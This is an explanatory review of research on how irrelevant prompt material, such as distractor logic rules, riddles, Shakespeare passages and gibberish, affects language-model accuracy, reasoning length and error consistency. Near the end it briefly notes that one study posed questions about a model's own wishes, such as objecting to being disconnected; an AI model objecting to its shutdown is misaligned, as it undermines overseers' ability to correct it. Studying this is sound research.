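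All the models ran with default settings, which suits a comparison of what ordinary users get but doesn't show what many of the models can do at their best. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, for example, can reason at length but did not do so here. Akimitsu also accessed every model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to other companies' servers, and some of those companies run open-weight models at reduced numerical precision.

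The lack of a filler passage of equal length is a more serious gap. Zheng and colleagues did test filler on logic puzzles, where they could also control exactly how the irrelevant material related to the problem.

### Logic puzzles with up to 20 irrelevant rules

Each puzzle in *QMFOL* consists of premises and a conclusion, and the model must say whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown. The premises describe the properties of one kind of thing, such as "if a food item is perishable and served hot, then it is not sour". Zheng and colleagues generated the logical structure by computer, had a language model put it into ordinary English, and then translated the English back into logic. They used a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions mechanically, to check that the answer was still the intended one.

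Some distractor rules were copies of a rule from the puzzle with one property replaced by a new one. Others were new rules that linked a property from the puzzle to up to four new properties. The distractors therefore share vocabulary with the premises, but they don't change whether the conclusion is true. Each puzzle contained 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 distractors, placed in random order among the other premises, and there were 576 puzzles at each level.

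| Model | Reasoning | No distractors | 10 distractors | 20 distractors | Change from 0 to 20 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 99.65% | 98.61% | 98.78% | −0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | High | 98.09% | 97.40% | 96.35% | −1.74 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 92.36% | 90.97% | 89.76% | −2.60 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | On | 97.22% | 92.19% | 87.85% | −9.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 85.94% | 78.99% | 76.56% | −9.38 |
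| GPT-5.4 | Off | 68.06% | 60.94% | 54.69% | −13.37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 87.67% | 73.09% | 66.15% | −21.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 76.74% | 61.98% | 50.35% | −26.39 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 99.65% to 98.78%, or from two wrong answers to seven. With so few errors, chance could account for much of the change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 81 wrong answers to 135, which is much harder to attribute to chance. High accuracy on the clean puzzles didn't guarantee a small loss. Qwen3.5-27B started within a percentage point of GPT-5.4 but lost more than five times as much accuracy.

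The table lists GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning on and off, and both lost far less accuracy with it on. Comparing each model with itself is a closer comparison than Akimitsu's, which was between groups of different models, and it gives a different result. But Qwen3-32B lost more accuracy than any other model even though it was reasoning, so a reasoning mode did not guarantee robustness.

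Some answers changed from wrong to right when the distractors appeared. GPT-5.4 at high effort, for example, failed one puzzle without distractors and solved it with five. Zheng and colleagues suggest that distractors can sometimes stimulate deeper thinking. Ordinary variation between runs is a simpler explanation, because each model answered each puzzle only once and the GPT, Gemini and Claude models ran at temperature one.

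To separate the effect of content from that of length, Zheng and colleagues added 600 tokens of unimportant filler to the clean puzzles, about as much text as 20 distractor rules. Qwen3-32B scored 75.69% with the filler, about a point below its clean score, but 50.35% with the rules. Nearly all of this model's loss therefore came from the rules' content or their position. Position may have mattered because the rules were mixed in with the premises, whereas the filler came after the puzzle.

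This makes it less likely that the length of the red herrings alone caused the 12-point loss in economics. Length alone could still be the cause, because the filler test covers only one model and one type of puzzle.

### Small models and unrelated rules

Even small models can often ignore large numbers of irrelevant rules if those rules have nothing in common with the problem. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested 16 open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. Each puzzle contained a chain of four rules, such as "if X₀ then X₁" and "if X₁ then X₂", and the models had to decide whether the last item followed from the first. The researchers mixed in up to 128 rules about other random symbols, which never connected to the chain.

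Nine of the 16 models stayed at or above 95% accuracy with up to 128 unrelated rules. The first clear drop was in Llama 3.1 8B, which fell to 90% with 32 rules. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 dropped the most, to 65% with 64 rules. It was not tested on more because, for most models, the experimenters stopped once accuracy fell below 95%. Reasoning models had no clear advantage, since four of the nine fell below 95% at some point, as did three of the seven other models.

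These scores are imprecise because each rests on only 20 puzzles. Three models scored 80% with 128 rules, which is compatible with an underlying accuracy of about 58% to 92%. A more basic problem is that the correct answer was always "true", so a model that answered "true" to every puzzle would have scored 100%.

In another part of the same test, Islam and colleagues added a statement that contradicted the chain, such as "X₂ is false", and counted only "indeterminate" as correct. The seven non-reasoning models almost never gave that answer, and usually replied "true". The prompt didn't tell them to use "indeterminate" for contradictory rules, so they may have misunderstood the task. But a model that followed the chain and ignored everything else would do well with unrelated rules and badly with a contradiction, as these models did. Their high scores with unrelated rules therefore don't establish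 that they can distinguish relevant statements from irrelevant ones.

### Details that suggest a wrong method

An irrelevant detail is harder to ignore when it could plausibly enter the calculation. Suppose we add to the printing problem that the office upstairs has a coffee machine. A solver can ignore this at once, because it doesn't affect the price of printing. Suppose we add instead that the office prints on both sides of the paper. The plans charge by the page, so Plan A is still cheaper. But a solver who takes the detail as a reason to count sheets will price 300 sheets instead of 600 pages and wrongly conclude that both plans cost £16, even though the arithmetic is correct and the explanation is coherent.

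The economics results look like this second kind of error, since correct reasoning fell about as much as correct answers while the explanations remained coherent. Akimitsu concludes that the red herring leads the models to the wrong economic mechanism. But the grades don't show whether the faulty solutions used the irrelevant passage, and someone would have to read the solutions to find out. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that distractors in synthetic arithmetic problems affected both the choice of solution path and the calculations.

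Comparisons within single experiments also suggest that a passage's connection to the problem affects how much accuracy falls. In the 2023 arithmetic test, accuracy depended on whether the added sentence shared wording with the problem, while changing the numbers in the sentence made little difference. In the logic puzzles, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by one point when filler was added and by 26 points when the added rules shared properties with the premises. These comparisons are better evidence than comparing economics with logic, because the problems and the model stay the same.

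But a distractor can do harm without suggesting a wrong method. In one published example from *QMFOL*, Qwen3-32B solved a puzzle without distractors but failed it when 15 were added. The premises implied that every food item was perishable, a conclusion the model needed. It missed this, considered what would happen with a non-perishable item, and answered "unknown". Nothing in its explanation shows that it relied on an irrelevant rule.

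Differences in settings may also explain some of the gap between the economics and logic results. Both experiments included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, but Akimitsu ran all three without reasoning. On the logic puzzles, GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost 13.4 points, close to the average loss of 12.8 points among the models Akimitsu ran without reasoning. This setting can't explain the whole gap, because the 17 models that used reasoning on the economics problems still lost 11.4 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most robust model on the logic puzzles, did not answer the economics problems because Akimitsu used it as the second grader.

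## Does longer reasoning protect a model, and do model families differ?

Longer reasoning protects models from irrelevant material in some tasks and makes them more susceptible to it in others. On Zheng and colleagues' logic puzzles, GPT-5.4 lost far less accuracy with reasoning on than with it off. But on counting questions in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all correctly without reasoning, and its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer.

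Each extra step gives a model another chance to notice that a detail is irrelevant, but also another chance to start using it. Suppose a model is working on the printing problem with the printer's price added. At each step, if it is ignoring the price, it has a 2% chance of starting to use it. If it is using the price, it has an 8% chance of dropping it. The chance that it is using the price after *n* steps is then

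*p*ₙ = 0.2 + (*p*₀ − 0.2) × 0.9ⁿ

where *p*₀ is the chance at the start. As the reasoning gets longer, this chance moves towards 20% from either direction. A model that begins by ignoring the price has a 13% chance of using it after ten steps, so reasoning has made it worse. A model that begins with a 50% chance is down to about 30%, so reasoning has helped. Real reasoning is less regular than this, but the calculation shows why the effect of extra steps can depend on how well a model would do without them.

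### Counting questions, grades and logic grids

Gema and colleagues tested nine models from the first half of 2025: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B; and DeepSeek R1. They looked for inverse scaling, which here means that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, and they varied the length in three ways:

- Controlled: the prompt set a budget of reasoning tokens and told the model to use all of it. For the OpenAI models, the experimenters chose low, medium or high effort instead, because these models can't switch reasoning off.
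- Cautioned: the prompt set a budget but said that the model didn't need to use it all.
- Natural: the prompt set no budget. Each model answered every question five times, and the experimenters ranked the answers from shortest to longest.

The natural method can't show that length causes errors. Suppose a model's reasoning goes off track in 20% of its runs, and these runs are always longer than the others and are the only ones with wrong answers. The longest of five runs will be wrong whenever there is at least one such run, which happens 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time. Accuracy would be almost 100% for the shortest runs and 33% for the longest, even though the extra length caused none of the errors. The other two methods give better evidence because the experimenter sets the budget.

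**Counting.** Each counting question mentions two things, such as an apple and an orange, and ends with a request like "Calculate how many fruits you have." The answer is always 2. One to five distractors, which are either probability riddles or snippets of Python code, appear between the two things and the request. One riddle gives a 61% probability that the fruits are a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange.

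| Models | Riddles, controlled | Riddles, natural | Python code, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models | Accuracy fell | Accuracy fell | Accuracy fell |
| Three OpenAI models | Stayed high | Stayed above 92% | Accuracy rose, from a lower level |
| Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | Rose with a little reasoning, then levelled off | Accuracy fell | Mixed |
| DeepSeek R1 | No clear trend | Fell from 70% to 30% with five riddles | Little change |

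The Claude models also lost accuracy on the riddles under the cautioned method, so the instruction to use the full budget doesn't explain their decline. In their written reasoning, the models often worked through the distractor, reached the simple answer, then returned to the distractor and gave a wrong number. The decline also appeared in Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 when another Claude model rewrote the distractors in more natural language.

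The OpenAI models' accuracy stayed stable on the riddles, but that doesn't mean they resist distraction in general. On the Python questions, they were less accurate than Claude Opus 4, even after Opus 4's accuracy had fallen to about 80%. On the riddles, o3 wrote less reasoning than Opus 4 and R1, which may partly explain its stable accuracy.

The OpenAI models had more trouble with familiar framings. Gema and colleagues wrote 812 questions that resemble famous paradoxes but ask for something trivial. For example, one gives the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are, which is 1. Model o3 did poorly on such questions, but improved when the prompt contained more distractors. They suggest that the distractors hid the resemblance to the paradox, so o3 answered the actual question instead of applying a memorised solution, but they couldn't read o3's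 reasoning to check this. Models from other developers also struggled. Claude Opus 4 and R1 lost accuracy on these questions as their reasoning budgets grew.

Other distractors did almost no harm. Remarks about philosophy or cognitive bias lowered counting accuracy by at most about two points in Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3. The same was true of a remark that suggested a wrong answer by saying that most language models would agree with a user who said there were four items. Longer reasoning also had little effect on accuracy on school arithmetic problems containing irrelevant sentences, which came from the 2023 study that began this line of research.

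In the regression task, models predicted the grades of 500 students from details such as study hours, sleep and stress. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini became less accurate with larger reasoning budgets, while Qwen3-32B became more accurate. Students' actual grades correlate at 0.73 with study hours and −0.10 with sleep. As Opus 4 went from no reasoning to its largest budget, the correlation of its predictions with study hours fell from 0.43 to 0.22, while their correlation with sleep rose from 0.30 to 0.57. Adding other students' details and grades to the prompt prevented the decline in accuracy in every model except o3-mini.

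The grade-prediction task is weaker evidence about irrelevant material than the counting task. Someone who hasn't seen the data could reasonably expect sleep to affect grades, and some of the other details, such as stress, do help predict grades. Longer reasoning made Opus 4 rely on a plausible guess that was wrong for these students.

The deduction task consists of 200 logic grid puzzles in which clues determine, for example, where the person who likes salmon is standing in a row. All but the largest puzzles include irrelevant clues. With the natural method, longer answers were less accurate in all nine models. With the controlled method, the three Claude models and o3-mini became more accurate overall as their budgets grew, and the other five showed no clear overall trend. We would expect this difference between the methods if models write more when they are already failing to solve the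 puzzle.

### Irrelevant text that shortens reasoning

The counting distractors made reasoning longer, but irrelevant text can also make it shorter. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before each of 400 olympiad mathematics problems. All five models wrote less reasoning and gave fewer correct answers.

| Model | Problem alone | With Shakespeare | Loss (points) | Fall in reasoning tokens |
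|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 9.8 | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 6.7 | 43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 5.7 | 32% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 4.0 | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 2.5 | 14% |

Models whose reasoning shrank more also lost more accuracy, but there are only five models, and Gemini's loss of 10 problems out of 400 could be chance. Shorter reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy much. The largest reduction in the paper, 74%, comes from a separate test in which a graduate-level science question followed an unrelated exchange in the same conversation, and Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points there. In repeated runs of 30 olympiad problems with Gemma and gpt-oss, the Shakespeare condition mainly lowered accuracy on the medium and hard problems.

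Most of the reasoning that the model left out was checking. On a set of easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer 12% sooner when the prompt contained irrelevant text, but wrote 36% less after that answer. Rodionov and colleagues then took nearly finished reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46% when it also contained 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The earlier reasoning was the same in both cases, so the added text itself made the model stop sooner.

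Making the models check their work again recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and less of it when the irrelevant text was still in the prompt. The experimenters added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the reasoning that the models had written with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt. With the plays still there, Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3%. With the plays removed, it reached 71.8% with the same reasoning and instruction, close to its 72.7% on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B improved less, to 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them.

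Training a model to keep its reasoning at the normal length despite irrelevant text reduced the loss of accuracy but didn't eliminate it. After this training, the small model Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT wrote almost as much with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text as without it. Adding the text still lowered its accuracy from 96.1% to 93.8%, compared with a drop from 94.5% to 91.4% before training.

Riddles lengthen reasoning while Shakespeare shortens it, possibly because a riddle or a piece of code gives the model something to work out, whereas a play or a finished proof doesn't. The amount of text can't fully explain the difference, because even a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%. Mathematical content isn't enough to lengthen reasoning either, since olympiad lemmas with their proofs shortened it about as much as Shakespeare did.

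### Questions about images

Some models trained to reason are more easily distracted than the models they were trained from. Sun, Zhan and colleagues tested this in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), using vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They added a true but irrelevant detail to each of 506 images and had people check that the correct answer hadn't changed.

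With added details, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 92.1% of its accuracy, while five reasoning models built on it kept between 84.4% and 90.3%. Qwen3-VL-8B kept 98.6%, and its Thinking version kept 95.3%. When the experimenters instead damaged the same images with blur, noise and similar effects, the reasoning models kept about as much of their accuracy as the originals. Poorer visual perception is therefore unlikely to explain their greater loss with added details.

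The difference within the Qwen3 pair is small. The original model's score fell by about 6 images and the Thinking version's by about 20. These comparisons also use separately trained models, so the training, rather than the length of the answers, may have made the reasoning models easier to distract.

In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) tested four open-weight models using the natural method. Adding extra objects to an image lowered accuracy, but the reasoning stayed about the same length. Adding extra sentences to a mathematics question also lowered accuracy, and it made the reasoning longer.

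The content of the models' reasoning mattered more than its length. Qwen3-VL was right more than 97% of the time when fewer than 20% of the visual features in its reasoning belonged to added objects, but its accuracy was close to zero when more than half did. When Bae and colleagues blocked the model from using its descriptions of the added objects to produce its final answer, accuracy rose. This suggests that the added objects affected the answer partly through the written reasoning.

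### Comparing model families

The table below collects results from four studies. All changes are in percentage points unless it gives a range of scores.

| Family | Model and setting | Added material | Effect on accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3, low to high effort | Riddles in counting questions | Little change | Gema and colleagues |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4, reasoning high / off | 20 logic rules | −1.7 / −13.4 | Zheng and colleagues |
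| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b, highest effort | Shakespeare before olympiad problems | −9.8 | Rodionov and colleagues |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Detail in an image | −3.6 | Sun and colleagues |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, no reasoning to long reasoning | Riddles in counting questions | Nearly 100% to 85–90% | Gema and colleagues |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning high | 20 logic rules | −9.4 | Zheng and colleagues |
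| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning high | 20 logic rules | −0.9 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Shakespeare before olympiad problems | −2.5 | Rodionov and colleagues |
| DeepSeek | R1, shortest to longest answers | Five riddles in counting questions | 70% to 30% | Gema and colleagues |
| DeepSeek | V3.2, reasoning on / off | 20 logic rules | −2.6 / −21.5 | Zheng and colleagues |
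| Qwen | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 20 logic rules | −26.4 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning on | 20 logic rules | −9.4 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Qwen | Qwen3-VL-8B, Thinking / original | Detail in an image | −4.0 / −1.2 | Sun and colleagues |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Shakespeare before olympiad problems | −4.0 | Rodionov and colleagues |

These results can't rank the families, because the tasks, the added material and the measurements differ. The counting results show how accuracy changed with the length of reasoning while the distractors stayed in the prompt. The other rows compare prompts with and without the added material.

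The logic puzzles allow a fairer comparison, and on them the model version and reasoning setting mattered more than the developer. Turning on reasoning reduced DeepSeek V3.2's loss by 19 points, and Qwen3.5-27B lost 17 points less than the older Qwen3-32B. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 differed by less than one point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost more than GPT-5.4, which fits the older difference between Claude and OpenAI models on the riddles. But Sonnet is not Anthropic's largest model line, and it was less accurate on the clean puzzles.

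Which of two models is more easily misled can depend on the kind of distraction. In Ravikiran and Vohra's test without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted a wrong answer more often than GPT-5.4 did when the answer came from an expert, but less often when it came from another AI assistant. A single model can also look robust in one test and fragile in another. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that lost no accuracy on Akimitsu's economics problems, yet longer reasoning made it worse at counting fruit.

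### When extra reasoning is useful

Extra reasoning helps most when a problem needs many steps and the model can't solve it reliably without them, as with DeepSeek V3.2 on the logic puzzles. Even then it may not be enough. Qwen3-32B had a large loss on the same puzzles, and reasoning models had losses similar to those of other models on the economics problems.

Longer reasoning helps little when a model can already ignore the added material, as with the philosophical remarks in the counting questions. It becomes risky when the model already has the right answer and the prompt gives it something else to work out. A long list of options may have a similar effect. Qwen3-8B did better on Gong and colleagues' stories when they stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens. Longer reasoning also may not help when a model lacks the necessary knowledge, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself more often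 in Arcuschin and colleagues' comparisons when it had a larger reasoning budget.

In the printing problem, a larger reasoning budget gives a model more chances to catch a mistake by checking the sums, but also more chances to introduce one by looking for a use for the printer's price.

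## Are the errors unpredictable or systematic?

The errors are partly systematic and partly unpredictable. If a prompt names a wrong answer, we can predict which mistake a model is likely to make, but not on which questions. Meaningless filler can reverse a model's answers to particular questions while leaving its average accuracy almost unchanged.

Predictability here covers four separate questions:

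- Does the irrelevant material lower accuracy on average?
- When a model goes wrong, does it give the same wrong answer each time?
- Can anyone tell in advance which questions will flip?
- Do different models flip on the same questions?

An error can be repeatable without being predictable or shared by other models. Suppose a model picks Plan B in every run once the printing problem mentions the price of the printer. That error is repeatable, but it may have been impossible to foresee, because the same model may ignore the price of the handset in a similar problem about phone contracts. A second model may ignore the printer's price and be swayed by the handset's.

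### Gibberish and average accuracy

In the main test of *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues used 10,000-token passages of gibberish. They left out common English strings, so the passages contained no facts, suggestions or candidate answers. Eight models, using little or no reasoning, answered up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard specialist questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

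The per-question change, Δᵢ, is the chance of a correct answer to question *i* with gibberish, averaged over ten different passages, minus the chance without it. Three scores for a set of *N* questions follow from it:

average change = (1/*N*) Σ Δᵢ

instability = (1/*N*) Σ |Δᵢ|

worst-tail degradation = −(the average of Δᵢ over the tenth of the questions with the lowest Δᵢ)

Suppose the gibberish lowers the chance of a correct answer by 0.5 on 8 of 100 questions, raises it by 0.5 on another 8, and doesn't change it on the other 84. The average change is zero, so someone who compared only the two average scores would conclude that the gibberish had no effect. But instability is (16 × 0.5)/100 = 0.08. The worst tenth consists of the 8 questions that lost 0.5 and 2 that didn't change, so worst-tail degradation is (8 × 0.5 + 2 × 0)/10 = 0.40.

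The results on MMLU-Pro follow this pattern in most models. The last two columns are percentages after subtraction of the estimated noise.

| Model | Accuracy without gibberish | Average change (points) | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8% | 15.9% |
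| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4% | 21.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3% | 47.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9% | 17.6% |

GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by −0.9 to +0.6 points on the four benchmarks. It was also the most consistently stable of the models that ran without reasoning, with instability of at most 4.9% and worst-tail degradation of at most 12.2%. The study's highest instability was 13.6%, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and its highest worst-tail degradation was 53.2%, for Mistral Large 3, both on GPQA.

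The Gemini figure is a poor example of hidden changes, because the model's average accuracy on GPQA rose by 8.5 points, which is obvious from the averages. Gibberish can change the average too, as when DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA. A low instability score can also mislead. GPT-4.1's score was only 1.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, but the model originally answered just 3.8% of the questions correctly, so it had few correct answers to lose.

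Chance accounts for a large part of the raw scores. GPT-5.5's measured instability on MMLU-Pro was 4.6%, of which 2.2 points would be expected from repeating the clean prompt. Chance can also exaggerate the fall on the worst tenth of questions, because choosing the questions with the largest falls favours those with unlucky runs. To check this, the experimenters used half of the runs to choose the worst tenth and the other half to measure how far it fell. This gave 12.0% for GPT-5.5 (95% interval 5.8% to 18.4%) and 51.8% for Mistral, slightly more than the corrected figures in the table, so the correction may subtract a little too much. On a question with a large real fall, chance makes the measured fall smaller about as often as it makes it larger, so there is little to subtract.

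If a longer prompt corrects as many answers as it spoils, a user who asks a model thousands of questions and cares only about the total number of errors loses nothing. The changes matter to someone who has found the answers to particular questions reliable and then puts those questions into a longer prompt. Zhang and colleagues are concerned with models that act in several steps, where one wrong step can trigger an action that can't be undone, and an unexpected improvement on another task doesn't make up for that.

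In two of their examples, GPT-5.4 got one question wrong and another right only when the prompt contained gibberish. Asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9 without gibberish, it first answered 19, then worked through the sum and corrected itself to 20. With gibberish, it added 11 and 9 to get 19 and kept that answer. Asked which of several listed vowels has no vertical line of symmetry, it chose Z, which isn't a vowel, when there was no gibberish. With gibberish, it correctly chose E.

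The type of error is easier to predict than the questions on which it will occur. GPT-5.5 classified GPT-5.4's errors on questions where accuracy had changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, calculation mistakes made up 62% of the errors that appeared with gibberish and 37% of those that disappeared. Answering a different question from the one in the prompt, as in the vowel example, made up 6% of the new errors and 21% of those that disappeared. On SimpleQA, nearly all the errors that appeared or disappeared were false facts, as expected in a test of factual recall.

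### Predicting which questions will change

Each model has its own fairly stable set of vulnerable questions. Zhang and colleagues randomly split each model's runs into two halves and calculated the change on each question separately in each half. The two sets of changes would be uncorrelated if they were only noise, but their correlation averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, 0.62 on GPQA, 0.60 on SimpleQA and 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated testing can therefore identify many of the questions on which gibberish affects a model.

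Without such a test, there is little evidence to rely on. To check whether ambiguity was a cause, the experimenters had three models flag questions that were unclear or lacked necessary information. The number of flags was unrelated to the size or direction of the change in GPT-5.4's accuracy.

The model's own uncertainty was a more useful predictor. Zhang and colleagues measured it as *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the chance of a correct answer without gibberish. This is 0.25 when the model is right half the time and about 0.05 when it is right 95% of the time. Uncertainty had a correlation of 0.21 with the size of the change but almost none with its direction. They estimated uncertainty and change from separate runs, because a lucky or unlucky batch of runs without gibberish would otherwise affect both and create a false correlation. The correlation is modest, but they estimate that measurement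 noise would have limited even a perfect relationship to a correlation of about 0.43.

A developer could therefore run the clean prompt repeatedly to find questions whose answers are more likely to change, but the runs wouldn't show whether those answers would get better or worse.

Results from one kind of filler carry over only partly to another. The experimenters also tried random words and word fragments, web pages, and earlier exchanges where the model answered other questions from the same benchmark. These exchanges caused the most instability on both benchmarks in the comparison. The average correlation of per-question changes between kinds of filler was 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

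Which questions change depends heavily on the length of the added text. In GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens of gibberish correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. In GPT-5.5, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.24. Noise lowers all of these correlations, especially when short passages cause small changes, but it affects the 100-token comparison too. Testing with a short passage is therefore a poor way to find the questions at risk in a long prompt.

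### Whether different models change on the same questions

Knowing where one model fails barely helps predict where another will. On both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the average correlation between two models' per-question changes was 0.00, and the 95% intervals extended at most 0.02 on either side. Noise can't explain this on MMLU-Pro, where it would have reduced a true correlation of 0.30 to no less than 0.22.

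Zhang and colleagues also listed the tenth of MMLU-Pro questions on which each model's accuracy fell most, and compared the lists. Each list has 50 of the 500 questions, so two lists chosen at random would share about 5. The models' lists had an overlap score of 0.09, which corresponds to about 8 shared questions. The lists of most improved questions overlapped to the same extent. This small excess over chance needn't mean that some questions are fragile. For example, if two models always answer the same easy questions correctly, neither can improve on them, so their lists of improvements come from a smaller pool and overlap more by chance.

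Further training can completely change which questions are fragile, so a list made for one version of a model may be useless for the next. In a separate experiment, the experimenters measured the probability that smaller open-weight models gave to the correct option, which avoids sampling noise. The changes in this probability for Gemma 4 12B before its developers trained it to act as an assistant had a correlation of only 0.01 with the changes afterward.

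That training also raised instability. Gemma's instability rose from 6.7% to 8.4% and its worst-tail degradation from 24.5% to 40.7%, although its accuracy on the clean questions improved from 58.5% to 78.5%. Qwen3.5-9B's instability rose from 3.7% to 6.3%, with hardly any gain in accuracy. In OLMo 3, whose developers publish versions from every stage of training, instability rose substantially after training on example responses, and again after training on preferences between responses. These comparisons don't isolate what in the training caused the rise, but they show that a more accurate model isn't necessarily more stable.

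### How much reasoning helps

Zhang and colleagues also raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro. Going from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced GPT-5.4's instability and worst-tail degradation and nearly closed its gap with GPT-5.5. Going from medium to high effort didn't reduce worst-tail degradation in either model.

GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode, but an instruction to think step by step had a similar effect:

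| Benchmark | Instability, ordinary prompt | Instability, step by step | Worst-tail degradation, ordinary prompt | Worst-tail degradation, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3% | 1.3% | 19.7% | 6.4% |
| GPQA | 5.6% | 2.3% | 22.7% | 3.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.0% | 0.8% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| SimpleQA | 3.1% | 1.7% | 11.8% | 7.6% |

SimpleQA, where most errors are false facts, improved less than MMLU-Pro and GPQA. A model can catch a slip in a sum by working through it again, but recalculating doesn't help if it misremembers who came second in a football group. At high effort, GPT-5.4 had largely stopped making new calculation errors on MMLU-Pro, but it still sometimes applied the wrong rule or answered a different question from the one asked.

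### One repeated wrong answer or several

Instability measures changes in the chance of a correct answer, so it can't show whether a model keeps making the same mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this with a standard statistical split of error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Error incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

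error incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error, where both sums run over all the questions

Suppose a question has four options and the first is correct. To calculate squared error, we write the correct answer as (1, 0, 0, 0) and an answer of "second option" as (0, 1, 0, 0). Every wrong answer is then at a squared distance of 1² + 1² = 2 from the correct one. Suppose also that two models are each right in 10% of their runs. When the first model is wrong, it always picks the same wrong option, while the second divides its mistakes evenly among the three wrong options. Both models have an average error of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

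| Split of answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 90% / 0% / 0% | 1.80 | 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 10% / 30% / 30% / 30% | 1.80 | 0.9² + 3 × 0.3² = 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The two models are equally inaccurate, but someone who had seen a few of the first model's answers could guess its next mistake.

Squared error, which Hägele and colleagues call the Brier score, is one of their three loss functions. Their main results for multiple-choice questions use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the logarithms of probabilities. Since the logarithm of zero is infinite, they first add 10⁻¹² to every probability. For the same two models, their KL formula gives an incoherence of about 0.11 and 0.73. The order is the same as under squared error, but the gap is much wider, so incoherence figures from the two formulas aren't interchangeable.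 The third loss function counts each answer only as right or wrong. Hägele and colleagues don't compute incoherence from it, because its bias and variance can't simply be added up over a set of questions.

Incoherence also rises when a model is sometimes right, even if its wrong answers never vary. If the model only ever makes one mistake on a question, squared-error incoherence equals its accuracy on that question. A lure that succeeds in 40% of runs and causes no other errors therefore produces an incoherence of 0.60. In the printing problem, where Plan B is the only wrong answer, incoherence would add no information beyond accuracy. Counting how many of the wrong answers are identical is a better way to find out whether mistakes repeat.

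### Reasoning length and scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, usually running each question at least 30 times. The tasks included GPQA, MMLU (an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro), software repairs, and multiple-choice questions about a model's own wishes, such as whether it would object to being disconnected. Incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer, and on software tasks where they took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding in a later summary.

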